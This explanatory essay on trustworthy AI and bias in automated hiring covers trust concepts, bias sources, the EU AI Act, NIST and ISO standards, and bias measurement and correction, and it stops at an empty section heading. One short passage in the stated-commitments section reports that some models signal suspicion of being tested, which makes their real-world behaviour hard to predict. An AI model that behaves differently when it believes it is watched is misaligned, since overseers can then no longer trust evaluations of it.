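# Can Trust Be Engineered into an AI Product? Ethics and Bias in Deployment

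## Trust, trustworthiness and bias in an AI product

Governments, companies and researchers use the term "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence that people have good reason to depend on, because it is accurate, safe, fair to different groups and open to inspection. Organisations that sell or use AI products want people to trust them, and many treat work on ethics and bias as a way to earn that trust. People disagree about whether such work can produce trust at all, partly because of the word itself. In *What does it mean for AI to be 'trustworthy'?*, the engineering researcher Zena Assaad points out that the EU's AI Act, a US executive order and Australia's framework for AI in government all promote trustworthy AI without defining trust.

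In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) reviewed 172 papers on responsible AI and found that researchers often use "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably. According to *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, by Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), "trustworthiness" itself has two meanings in the literature. Some writers mean a real attribute of a system, while others mean a user's impression of it. A product with a good reputation and a hidden fault would be trustworthy only in the second sense.

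### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform as needed. A family relies on its food shop when it plans dinner without keeping a spare meal at home. People rely in the same way on chairs, alarm clocks and the weather.

Trust is an attitude that one person has towards another, and trustworthiness is a property of that other person. A family that trusts a shopkeeper knows that the shopkeeper could sell it bad meat, cannot check every packet, and accepts that vulnerability. The shopkeeper is trustworthy if competent and careful, whatever the neighbours think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes the same distinction.

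In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier (1986) writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." She imagines that someone has deliberately poisoned food on the local shop's shelves. Customers keep buying there anxiously, perhaps because they have nowhere else to go, and count on the new security guards to frighten the poisoner off. Many philosophers conclude that trust is reliance plus something more, though they disagree about what else it requires.

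We usually trust someone to do a particular thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a neighbour you would trust to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. Trust also requires some risk. "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust," the philosopher Onora O'Neill said in a lecture hosted online by the University of Cambridge.

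Because the attitude and the property belong to different people, either can be present without the other. For the shop, that gives four situations:

| | The shop deserves trust | The shop does not deserve trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Customers trust it** | They eat well and save themselves the worry | Sooner or later somebody falls ill |
| **Customers do not trust it** | They drive across town to a dearer shop for nothing | They stay away, and they are right to |

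People make the same mistakes with machines. Duenser and Douglas describe people who overestimate an automated system and use it where it is unsafe, and people who underestimate a good one and leave it switched off. A survey that asks how many people trust AI doesn't measure whether that trust is warranted. O'Neill, in a chapter on linking trust to trustworthiness, finds it puzzling that so much research measures only trust, since a rise in trust is good when the system is trustworthy and bad when it isn't.

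### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company sells a tool for ranking job applicants, and a hospital group buys it to fill office jobs. Four hundred people apply for one post. The tool uses each applicant's CV to give them a score out of 100, then sorts the list by score. A recruiter starts reading at the top and invites ten people to interview.

The tool is invented, but similar ones are common. *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination* (Sheard, 2025), which draws on interviews with Australian recruiters, career consultants and AI developers, cites estimates that about 30% of Australian organisations and 42% of companies worldwide use predictive AI in recruitment. The European Commission's *Employment* page on the AI Act describes nearly the same product. The Commission classes such tools as high-risk, which brings extra legal duties, because the ranking is a primary input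 to recruiters' decisions and could push women or disabled applicants down the list. Recruiters can overrule the ranking, but this does little for applicants so far down that recruiters never reach them. The extra duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) moved the date for hiring tools to 2 December 2027.

Five parties have a stake in the tool, and "trust" asks something different of each.

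The provider is the software company that makes the system and puts its name on it. It mostly asks others to trust it, but it also has to trust its suppliers and customers. Sheard reports that vendors of hiring systems usually buy their training data from third parties and lack the means to audit it thoroughly. The provider also depends on its customers to use the system for its intended purpose.

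The hospital group is the deployer, which *Article 3* of the AI Act (European Commission) defines as an organisation using an AI system under its own authority. It has to decide whether to believe the provider's claims about accuracy and fairness, usually without seeing how the tool works inside, and consider its own legal position.

Forty times a day, the recruiter has to decide whether to accept the tool's score for a candidate or read the CV. The recruiter did not choose the tool. As Duenser and Douglas note, people at work sometimes have to use technology from developers they distrust, so daily use of a product is poor evidence that its users trust it.

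A regulator, which in the EU would be a national market surveillance authority, must withhold trust until it sees evidence. It needs assurance, meaning tests, audits or certificates offered to people who cannot inspect a system themselves. It might ask for impact ratios, which compare the rates at which the tool selects different groups. It then has to decide whether to trust whoever produced the figures.

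Applicants have the most to lose from a screening tool and the least say in its use. They did not choose the product or see a demonstration of it, and they may not know that it exists. Sheard finds that the use of these systems tends to be invisible to job seekers and that their results are hard to contest. If trust means accepting vulnerability to another, it is hard to say that these applicants trust the tool, because nobody asked them to accept their vulnerability to it. Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* that one job seeker alleges a single vendor's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him.

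### How bias enters the tool

Bias in an AI product is a systematic difference, judged unfair, in how the system treats or serves groups of people. A tool that misreads one CV in fifty is inaccurate if the errors are random, but biased if they fall mostly on people who trained abroad. Anti-discrimination law covers certain groups, called protected groups, which are defined by characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability.

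The software company collects past applications, marks the ones that led to a good hire, and runs a program that looks for patterns separating those from the rest. A new CV then scores well if it resembles the CVs of earlier good hires. Most of the rules come from these patterns, and nobody at the company writes a rule against women. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, mapped the points at which such a process can go wrong, and four of them matter most for the ranking tool.

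The best-known source of bias is past decisions, which produce what is called historical bias. If the hospital group's managers preferred men for ten years, most of the good hires on record will be men, and the program will reward whatever men's CVs have in common. Deleting the applicant's sex from the file does not solve the problem, because other words carry the same information. Amazon developed a hiring system that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", which Sheard calls the most famous case of its kind. More careful data collection alone would not have prevented this. *ECHO* (2025), a paper on anticipating harms from AI, explains that even a flawless sample of an unequal past reproduces the inequality.

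The hospital group wants to hire people who will do the job well, but no database records that directly, so the provider uses a measurable proxy, perhaps managers' ratings or how long people stayed. Suresh and Guttag call the resulting error measurement bias. In *'Algorithm discrimination'*, Sheard told SBS News that some CV screening systems reject people for gaps in their employment history. Women tend to take more time out of work to look after children and parents. A gap therefore indicates a person's sex more reliably than it indicates poor work, and a tool that penalises gaps will penalise women even if it has no data on sex.

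When data includes very few examples of a group, a fault that researchers call representation bias, a program has little basis for assessing applicants from that group. Employers have less data on staff with disabilities, and Sheard adds that this data is likely to be incomplete and of low quality. Information Age's *AI in hiring risks harm at unprecedented speed and scale* gives figures for HireVue, a US company that sells video interviews, from Sheard's research. Only 6% of HireVue's applicant data came from Australia and New Zealand, compared with nearly 80% from North America. The software that transcribed its interviews had an error rate below 10% for speakers of US English and up to 22% for non-native speakers with other accents. These applicants could therefore be scored on an inaccurate transcript of a good answer.

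The last of the four, deployment bias, arises after the sale. Suppose the provider built the ranking tool to help recruiters decide which CVs to read first, but the hospital group, short of recruiters, sets it to reject everyone who scores below 60. The software is the same, but a modest error that would have moved an applicant from tenth place to thirtieth now gets the applicant rejected. *ECHO* singles out this drift from assisting people to acting without them. Because bias can arise this way, a provider alone cannot promise a fair product, and the EU's 2026 regulation acknowledges that harmful biases may result from what deployers do.

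Many newer tools pass CVs to a general-purpose language model, which its provider may replace every few months. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen language models as hiring screeners, using more than 24,000 paired job postings per model to see how the race of otherwise comparable applicants changed the outcome. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points, the same direction of bias that field experiments have found among human employers. Across later generations the direction reversed, in favour of Black applicants, and the results also varied with the company behind the model and the model's size. The paper treats both directions as unfair. For a buyer, a test that found no bias last year may have been run on a model the product no longer uses.

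### Three things "engineering trust" can mean

A company that says it is engineering trust into the ranking tool may mean any of three projects, which require different work and can conflict.

Engineering trust into an AI product may mean making the product deserve trust. This requires work on the tool and the organisation around it: better data, a better proxy, tests on each group, and a way for applicants to complain and get an answer. These changes could all succeed without any recruiter noticing.

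Engineering trust into an AI product may mean making users' trust accurate, so that it rises and falls with how well the tool performs. Researchers call this calibrated trust, and Assaad argues for something similar, a "Goldilocks" amount of trust. Suppose the company adds a warning to its CV-screening tool for CVs from any country that is rare in the tool's data. If recruiters then trust those scores less, the design has worked. The warning is meant to prevent overreliance, which is following the system's output when it is wrong.

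Engineering trust may also mean making users trust the product more. A friendlier screen or a badge with the word "ethical" on it might do this, whether or not the product itself has changed. O'Neill remarks that information about people's attitudes is useful to those who want to influence them, and a sales department has obvious reasons to want that.

Applicants benefit directly when a hiring tool deserves trust, and indirectly when recruiters know when to doubt it. Increasing recruiters' trust alone does not help applicants, and it harms them if the tool is biased. Companies seldom say which of these three aims they are pursuing, and a single measure, such as publishing the results of a bias test, can serve all three.

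There are five main views on how far trust can be engineered into an AI product. The most optimistic is that a product is trustworthy if it meets a list of requirements, so an organisation that meets them has built in the grounds for trust. A second view, from research on automation, is that designers should aim to make users' trust match the product's real performance. Many philosophers argue that people can rely on a product but cannot trust it, because trust is appropriate only towards beings that can have goodwill or make commitments. Others think that people who say they trust an AI product are really trusting the institutions behind it, such as its maker, its auditors and the state. The most sceptical view is that organisations should not aim for trust, because they can win it without deserving it.

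## The view that trust can be built in by meeting requirements

A hygiene inspector checks a food shop's fridge temperature, the dates on its meat, whether there are mouse droppings, and when the staff last had training. Each check has a pass mark, though none directly measures whether the shop deserves trust. A family that knows the shop passed has a good reason to buy its chicken there without inspecting anything itself.

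Standards bodies, regulators and many companies want to break the trustworthiness of an AI product into properties such as accuracy, security and fairness, set a requirement for each, and test the product against those requirements. If the product passes, people who depend on it have evidence that it deserves their trust.

One argument for this approach is that nobody has time to assess everything they depend on. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (Ho and Caals, 2024), a sympathetic reading of the EU's law, makes this argument. It describes the Act as dividing the work of checking among providers, deployers and public bodies, and giving everyone else proxies for trustworthiness, such as a certificate. Requirements also give engineers specific instructions, such as "report the error rate separately for applicants over fifty", in place of "be trustworthy", which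 nobody can follow as an instruction. And a regulator can show that a company missed a written requirement much more easily than that it broke a general promise to be ethical.

### The main lists of requirements

The best-known list of requirements is in the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in 2019. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) describes how the guidelines work. Trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. The ethical part rests on four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), and seven requirements put all of this into practice. In 2020 the group turned the seven requirements into a checklist that organisations can use to assess their own systems.

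The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework also lists seven items, which NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) calls characteristics. The table roughly matches these with the European requirements and adds an example for the tool that ranks job applicants.

| EU expert group | Nearest NIST characteristic | A possible requirement for the ranking tool |
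|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None of its own | Recruiters can overrule a score, and have time to |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | The same CV gets the same score on Monday and Tuesday |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | The provider deletes CVs after a fixed period |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Applicants learn that software scored them, and on what |
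| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | The provider reports selection rates for each protected group |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None of its own | The provider reports how much electricity the tool uses |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | A named manager answers complaints |

NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for its other characteristics, since there is little point in securing a hiring tool that cannot identify good clerks. Accountability and transparency relate to all the others, because outsiders can hardly judge whether an opaque system is fair or safe. NIST also warns that balanced predictions do not make a system fair. A hiring tool could select disabled and non-disabled applicants at equal rates while its online form excludes blind people who use screen readers.

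The agreement between lists supports this view. Papademas and colleagues compared the seven European requirements with ten reviews of AI ethics guidelines, the largest of which covered 200 documents. Each requirement had a counterpart among the most common principles. The reviews probably share many documents, so they are not independent, but they do suggest that the European list is not unusual. Regulators also keep producing new lists. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) gives its examiners a framework with sixteen components for judging banks' AI, including data governance, privacy, testing and internal audit.

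The NIST framework is voluntary, and arc42's *NIST AI RMF* describes it as a process for managing risk rather than a fixed set of controls. An organisation that follows it sets its own thresholds. According to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for risk managers, the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell NIST to revise the framework and remove certain language, though the four core functions stay. The plan's list of wording to remove includes references to diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still lists version 1.0 as under revision, and the agency's main addition in 2026 has been an April concept note on AI in critical infrastructure. A new government can therefore change what counts as trustworthy under the framework without any product changing. Mehrotra and colleagues similarly call trustworthiness a contested concept shaped by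 those with the power to define it.

Companies can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international standards bodies published in 2023. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an online guide, describes it as the certifiable complement to NIST's framework. The certificate covers an organisation's management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks that govern its AI work, but not the product itself. An auditor checks whether the software company has a procedure for finding and handling bias and whether staff follow it, but does not establish that the ranking tool treats women fairly.

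The log is still worth having, because good management can continue after the language model inside the product changes, while a test result often no longer applies. But a hospital group would be wrong to treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a judgment of the ranking tool.

### How the AI Act turns the idea into law

The 2019 guidelines were voluntary, but they inspired the first draft of the EU's AI Act, as *Keep Trusting* notes. The Act entered into force in August 2024. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Act bans nine practices at the highest level, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk uses, such as exam scoring, credit scoring and CV sorting, are legal but must meet strict requirements. Limited-risk systems mainly have to disclose what they are, so a chatbot must let people know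 that they are talking to a machine. The Act adds almost no requirements for systems at the lowest level.

The high-risk duties turn much of the expert group's list into legal obligations for the company that makes the ranking tool. The company must run a risk management process and train the tool on relevant and sufficiently representative data. It must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and correct them. It must keep technical records, write instructions for the hospital group, and design the tool so that a person can understand its limits and overrule it. The hospital group's own duties include assigning oversight to staff with the competence and authority to carry it out.

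Before selling the tool, the company has to complete a conformity assessment to check that the product meets the Act's requirements. For some high-risk systems, an outside organisation, which the Act calls a notified body, does the checking, but for hiring tools the company does it itself. The company then signs a declaration and marks the product with the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles.

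Technical standards were supposed to help companies comply. If a product meets a harmonised standard, a European standard written to match the law, regulators presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The standards were late, and so were the national bodies that oversee conformity assessment. The European Union gives both delays as reasons for Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the high-risk duties. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 in favour, with 174 abstentions.

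| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Eight of the nine bans | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Added in 2026 | December 2026 |
| Duties for standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, as a safety component | August 2027 | August 2028 |

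Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay only postpones the problem, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks the demands are reasonable would object instead that, until December 2027, a hospital group can buy a ranking tool that nobody has had to assess under the Act.

The Commission says the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer." This could mean that Europeans will have good grounds for trust, or that they will in fact trust AI. The Act can provide good grounds only if its requirements are the right ones and someone enforces them, and the duties for high-risk systems have not started. No law can ensure that people will trust AI, and *Beyond Trustworthy AI* points out that the Act itself sets no explicit goal for human trust.

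### Whether acceptable risk is the same as trustworthiness

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the EU has confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The 2021 draft they studied banned systems with unacceptable risks and required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be acceptable. It relied on conformity assessment to secure a high level of trustworthiness, so in effect it treated a product as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable.

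A risk that one party accepts may be unacceptable to another. Suppose the ranking tool mistakenly puts three in every hundred good applicants near the bottom of the list. The software company may accept that because tired recruiters make mistakes too. The hospital group may accept it because, with four hundred applicants for one post, it will find someone good anyway. An applicant who has been turned down sixty times by similar tools may not accept it. The draft mostly left this judgement to the developer, who wants to sell the product. It defined roles for providers, users and distributors, but Laux and colleagues found none for the people a system makes decisions about.

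They also object to deciding whether a product is trustworthy before it goes on sale. They argue that an organisation establishes trustworthiness over time, through repeated controls, communication and accountability, and that one assessment is not enough. They add that when an outside body does the assessment, the developer pays for it and may be able to choose the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to please the developer.

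Finally, they doubt that the law will make people trust AI. They searched for research on trust in public-sector AI, found 541 papers and kept the 71 that fitted their criteria, 33 of them empirical. None of those studies had participants from the EU, so the Commission had almost no direct evidence for its prediction of how Europeans would respond to the law.

Some of this criticism applies less to the Act as passed. Deployers must now tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and in many cases those people can ask for an explanation. The charge that the Act relies on a single verdict was always too strong, because the draft and final versions both require providers to manage risks throughout a system's life and monitor it after sale.

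According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Commission wanted providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", while the Parliament wanted to ask what was "reasonably" acceptable. The final text requires providers to reduce risks as far as is technically feasible and then to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Every safety regime has to accept some risk, because bridges, medicines and lifts all carry some, and nothing would pass a standard that allowed none. But that doesn't justify letting the seller of a hiring tool decide how much is acceptable. Building codes and medicines regulators usually take that decision away from the seller.

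Ho and Caals accept that the Act's proxies have limits. They do not expect the standard proxies to be adequate for systems still in supervised trials or real-world testing, where they think trust has to come from the participation of the people involved.

### Whether the requirements can all be met at once

A second objection is that requirements can conflict, and a list does not show which should take priority. The company needs to know which applicants are disabled to find out whether the ranking tool disadvantages them, but the privacy requirement discourages it from asking. A model simple enough for a recruiter to understand may rank people less accurately than one that nobody can understand. NIST gives the example of privacy techniques that reduce accuracy when data is scarce, which can then affect fairness. It concedes that analysis can identify and measure a trade-off but does not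 settle what to do about it, because that depends on the values at stake.

Two honest companies could therefore make opposite choices and both call their products trustworthy. A less honest one could choose whatever was cheapest and describe that choice as balanced. Companies may also drift towards whatever is easiest to measure, and a tool's accuracy is easier to score than its effect on somebody's dignity. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that research tended to favour technical precision over social and ethical considerations.

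Papademas and colleagues try to make assessment less subjective by adapting PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them, to calculate how trust spreads among the parts of a system. However, someone still has to decide which parts to include in the calculation and how they connect.

Defenders of lists of requirements have better replies. The expert group ruled out some trade-offs: it treated human dignity as absolute, and said that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not go ahead in that form. Legislators can also settle a particular conflict, as the EU did when it allowed companies to process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect bias. NIST considers a system only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic, so excellent security cannot make up for unfairness.

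The most persuasive reply is that a general list shouldn't rank its items. Explanations matter a great deal when software rejects a job applicant but very little when it moves an email to spam. Any ranking that suited both would be useless. On this view, a company uses the general list to learn which questions to ask, and has to answer them for each product.

### Trustworthiness as stated commitments

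Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, develops a way of doing this that he credits to Jacovi and colleagues, who define trustworthiness as a system's ability to fulfil explicit commitments set in advance, which they call contracts. Ferrario calls a system's full set of contracts its trustworthiness profile. His examples of contracts include keeping accuracy above 90% and keeping the false positive rate in every demographic group at or below 7.5%. For the ranking tool, the second could mean that it marks no more than 7.5% of the suitable applicants from any group as unsuitable.

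The definition also allows trustworthiness to change. In Ferrario's simplest example, accuracy is the only commitment, and the system's level of trustworthiness is 1 while accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 while it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 below that. If the labour market changes and the tool's accuracy slips from 92% to 85%, its level drops to 0.5 until the company retrains it. This partly meets Laux and colleagues' demand that trustworthiness be a matter of conduct over time.

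The definition also makes conflicts easier to see. A company that gives up two points of accuracy to lower the error rate for one group has to state both figures, so a buyer can object before signing. But the definition does not show that the company chose well. If a company promises 60% accuracy and its tool delivers that, the tool meets the definition and is still a poor way to choose staff. The definition also leaves open who should decide on the commitments. Designers usually write them, and the hospital group can at least negotiate over them, but applicants normally have no say.

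Stated commitments are much easier to write for a product with one job than for a general-purpose language model, which might rank CVs in one office and draft legal letters in the next. RAI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists certifying general-purpose AI among the emerging challenges. A provider can narrow the problem by making commitments only for a specific product it has built on the model, such as a CV-ranking tool.

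Every version of this approach also assumes that a product will behave the same way in use as it did in its tests. Some models' outputs include suspicions that they are being tested. The AI company Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, Help Net Security reported in November 2026.

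## How organisations test for bias and reduce it

A company required to manage bias must find out whether its product treats some groups worse than others, and then do something about it. For the tool that ranks job applicants, this takes seven steps, which the software company and the hospital group share. Each can easily assume that the other has done a step that neither has done.

| Step | Who usually does it | A common gap |
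|---|---|---|
| Choose the groups and the harm | The provider, ideally with the deployer | Tests cover sex and race but leave out disability |
| Obtain data on group membership | The deployer, which deals with applicants | Nobody asks applicants, because the data is sensitive |
| Measure | The provider before sale, then the deployer | Nobody tests the tool with the cut-off the hospital group uses |
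| Find the cause | The provider's engineers | The team adjusts the result without learning what produced it |
| Correct | The provider, though the deployer can change the cut-off | Nobody measures again afterwards |
| Document | The provider | The document covers only the underlying model |
| Monitor after release | The deployer, with the provider's help | Nobody has the job |

The software used to build such products can make these steps easy to skip. In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) used hiring data to test eight tools that build predictive models automatically. Many of their users are not data scientists. Only a few of the tools gave visible warnings about bias, and few had a built-in way to monitor it after release. They relied heavily on users to notice problems, so an HR manager could build a screening model without being prompted to compare its results for men and women.

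### Choosing the groups and the harm

A list of who advanced is enough to check whether fewer women than men get past the screening. To check whether the tool rejects women who would have done the job well, the company needs to know how rejected applicants would have performed, but the hospital group never saw them work.

Bias can also be hard to detect in small groups. A tool might treat women and Black applicants well on average but treat older Black women badly. If the hospital group splits 600 applicants by sex, four ethnic groups and three age bands, it gets 24 groups with an average of 25 people each, which is usually too few to tell a real gap from chance. Disability is harder still, because it covers conditions that have little in common. Software that scores recorded interviews might serve a wheelchair user well and a person with a stammer badly, and a single average for disabled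 applicants would not show the difference.

### Why testing needs sensitive data

To test for bias, a company has to know its applicants' sex or ethnicity, because other details on a CV can stand in for them. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2025) gives the example of a government agency that looks for students who falsely claim to live away from home to get a larger grant. Its system uses each student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' house. These details might together predict ethnicity, and the agency can find out only by comparing them with the students' actual ethnicity. The example comes from a real Dutch audit, in which the auditors lacked the sensitive data and had to test for bias against groups that the law does not specifically protect.

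European privacy law used to make such tests difficult. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle bans the use of certain sensitive data, including data on four of the six characteristics that EU discrimination directives protect: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. The ban does not cover age or sex, so the software company could always compare men with women. An organisation can also ask people for explicit consent, but van Bekkum notes that in many situations it cannot obtain valid consent. A job applicant, for instance, may not feel free to refuse.

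The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, widened it. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, a provider of a high-risk system may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and the provider meets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
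- The provider limits reuse of the data by technical means and protects it with up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the provider keeps a record of access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
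- The provider's records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Deployers, and providers of other AI systems, may now do the same under the same conditions. They must be looking for bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The hospital group can therefore use data on applicants' ethnicity to test the ranking tool if it meets these conditions, but the extension does not require it to test. In a joint opinion of January 2026, summarised by the National Law Review, the EU's data-protection authorities had asked for the permission to stay narrow and limited to what was strictly necessary.

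Under these conditions, the hospital group can't hand its applicants' answers to the software company, so it would probably have to run the test itself and pass on only the totals. Van Bekkum read the original exception as allowing providers to examine the data they had used to build a system, but not to look for bias in the finished model or bias that appears when a customer uses it in a new setting. Article 4a refers to the same duties, so this limit may still bind providers. The wording for deployers doesn't refer to those duties, so the hospital group may be freer to check what happens to real applicants.

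### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who advance. Suppose 400 people from group A and 200 from group B apply for the hospital group's office jobs over several months. The tool passes 120 people from group A, a selection rate of 30%, and 42 from group B, a rate of 21%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For group B it is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70.

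In 1978 US agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign that a selection method may be disadvantaging a group. The ranking tool fails this test, but it would have passed if six more people from group B had advanced. That would have brought the total to 48, the group's rate to 24% and its ratio to exactly 0.80.

With 600 applicants, the gap is probably not due to chance. If the tool were equally likely to pass people from either group, a gap of nine percentage points or more would occur about 2% of the time. With only 60 applicants, the ratio would mean very little. If 12 of 40 people from group A and 4 of 20 from group B advanced, the ratio would be 0.67, but advancing one more person from group B would raise it to 0.83.

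The ratio also depends on the employer's cut-off score. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, score 801 real applicants for Texas teaching jobs on a scale of 1 to 5. When only a 5 was enough to be selected, Black and Hispanic applicants were selected more often than White applicants. When a 4 was enough, White applicants were selected more often, and when a 3 was enough, the groups were nearly level. Some of these differences were too imprecise to rely on, but a software company that tests one cut-off cannot assume that the result holds for a customer who uses another.

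An impact ratio doesn't show what caused a gap. The tool may be marking group B down for something irrelevant, or group B may include fewer people with the right experience. If the hospital group knows which applicants were suitable, it can also compare how often the tool rejects suitable people from each group. However, measures like these can conflict.

### Finding the cause: the health-care algorithm

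The best case for treating bias as an engineering problem comes from American health care. Hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that give extra help, such as more time with nurses. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score without using race. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) compared risk scores with medical records for about 6,000 Black patients and 43,500 White patients at one hospital. They found that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the score that automatically put patients forward for extra help, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients.

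The researchers traced the gap to the algorithm's use of predicted cost to identify the patients with the greatest need, whom the programme was meant to serve. The American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because poorer patients find it harder to get care. So the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though it predicted cost well for both groups.

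The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the company then tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They reduced the bias by changing what the algorithm predicted, without adding points to Black patients' scores or removing any input data.

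Most products are harder to repair than the hospital algorithm. The hospital's records included a measure of health that was separate from cost, so the researchers could see the gap and had a better target ready, and the company cooperated. The 84% figure also comes from rerunning the algorithm on existing records, so it shows that the scores matched need better, but not that patients became healthier. For the ranking tool, the closest equivalent to a medical record is a manager's rating, which may reflect the manager's own bias, and rejected applicants have no rating.

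### Three places to correct bias

When a company can't simply choose a better target, it can change the data, the training or the outputs.

Reweighing changes the data by making some past records count for more than others. Suppose the company's records show that employers hired 240 of 600 men and 80 of 400 women, or 32% of all applicants. If hiring had been unrelated to sex, they would have hired 32% of each group, which is 192 men and 128 women. The company therefore counts each hired man's record as 192 ÷ 240, or 0.8 records, and each hired woman's as 128 ÷ 80, or 1.6. It adjusts the rejected applicants' records in the same way, so both sexes have a hiring rate of 32% in the weighted data. The method needs little computation, but it assumes that none of the original gap reflected a real difference between the applicants. It also counts 80 women's CVs as 128, so anything odd about those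 CVs has more influence on the tool.

Training normally searches for the version of a program that makes the fewest errors. Engineers can add a penalty for unequal treatment, so that the program minimises

error rate + λ × gap in selection rates

where λ (lambda) is a number the engineers choose. Suppose one version makes errors on 10% of applicants and has a gap of 9 percentage points, and another makes errors on 12% and has a gap of 2 points. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.109 and 0.122, so training prefers the more accurate version. With λ at 0.5, they are 0.145 and 0.130, and it prefers the more equal one. The usual cost is accuracy, though if the old hiring decisions were prejudiced, some of the "errors" are cases where the tool declined to copy them. The method also requires control over training, which a company that rents a language model from someone else may not have.

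Changing the outputs can be done with any model. The company could keep the pass mark at 60 for group A and lower it for group B, perhaps to 57, until six more people pass and the ratio reaches 0.80. But an applicant who scored 58 would then advance only if they belonged to group B. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The hospital group would also have to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and the cause of the unequal scores would remain.

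After any of these changes, the company has to measure bias again, on applicants it did not use to design the correction. It should also check groups it was not trying to help, since a change that closes the gap between men and women can widen the gap between younger and older applicants.

### Documenting the product and monitoring it

Three kinds of document have become common. A datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, records who collected a dataset, why, from whom, and what is missing. With a datasheet for HireVue's interview software, an Australian employer could have seen straight away how little of the applicant data came from Australia and New Zealand. A model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, briefly describes a trained model's intended uses, the uses its makers advise against, and its results for different groups. AI laboratories publish much longer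 system cards when they release new models, some of more than 200 pages.

A hospital group that reads these documents learns what the maker tested and chose to publish. If the ranking tool runs on a rented language model, the model's system card doesn't cover the tool's scoring instructions, the hospital group's cut-off or its applicants. The software company has to document those itself.

Somebody also has to keep measuring bias after the system is sold. Van Bekkum matches the stages of a system's life to the roles in the AI Act, assigning building and testing mostly to the provider, and use and monitoring to the deployer. The hospital group could recalculate its impact ratios every few months, and again whenever the model, the cut-off or the advertised jobs change. This division is awkward in practice. When the software company replaces the model, it doesn't know what happens to the applicants,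 and the hospital group can see who gets hired but not why the scores changed.

### Testing language models for bias

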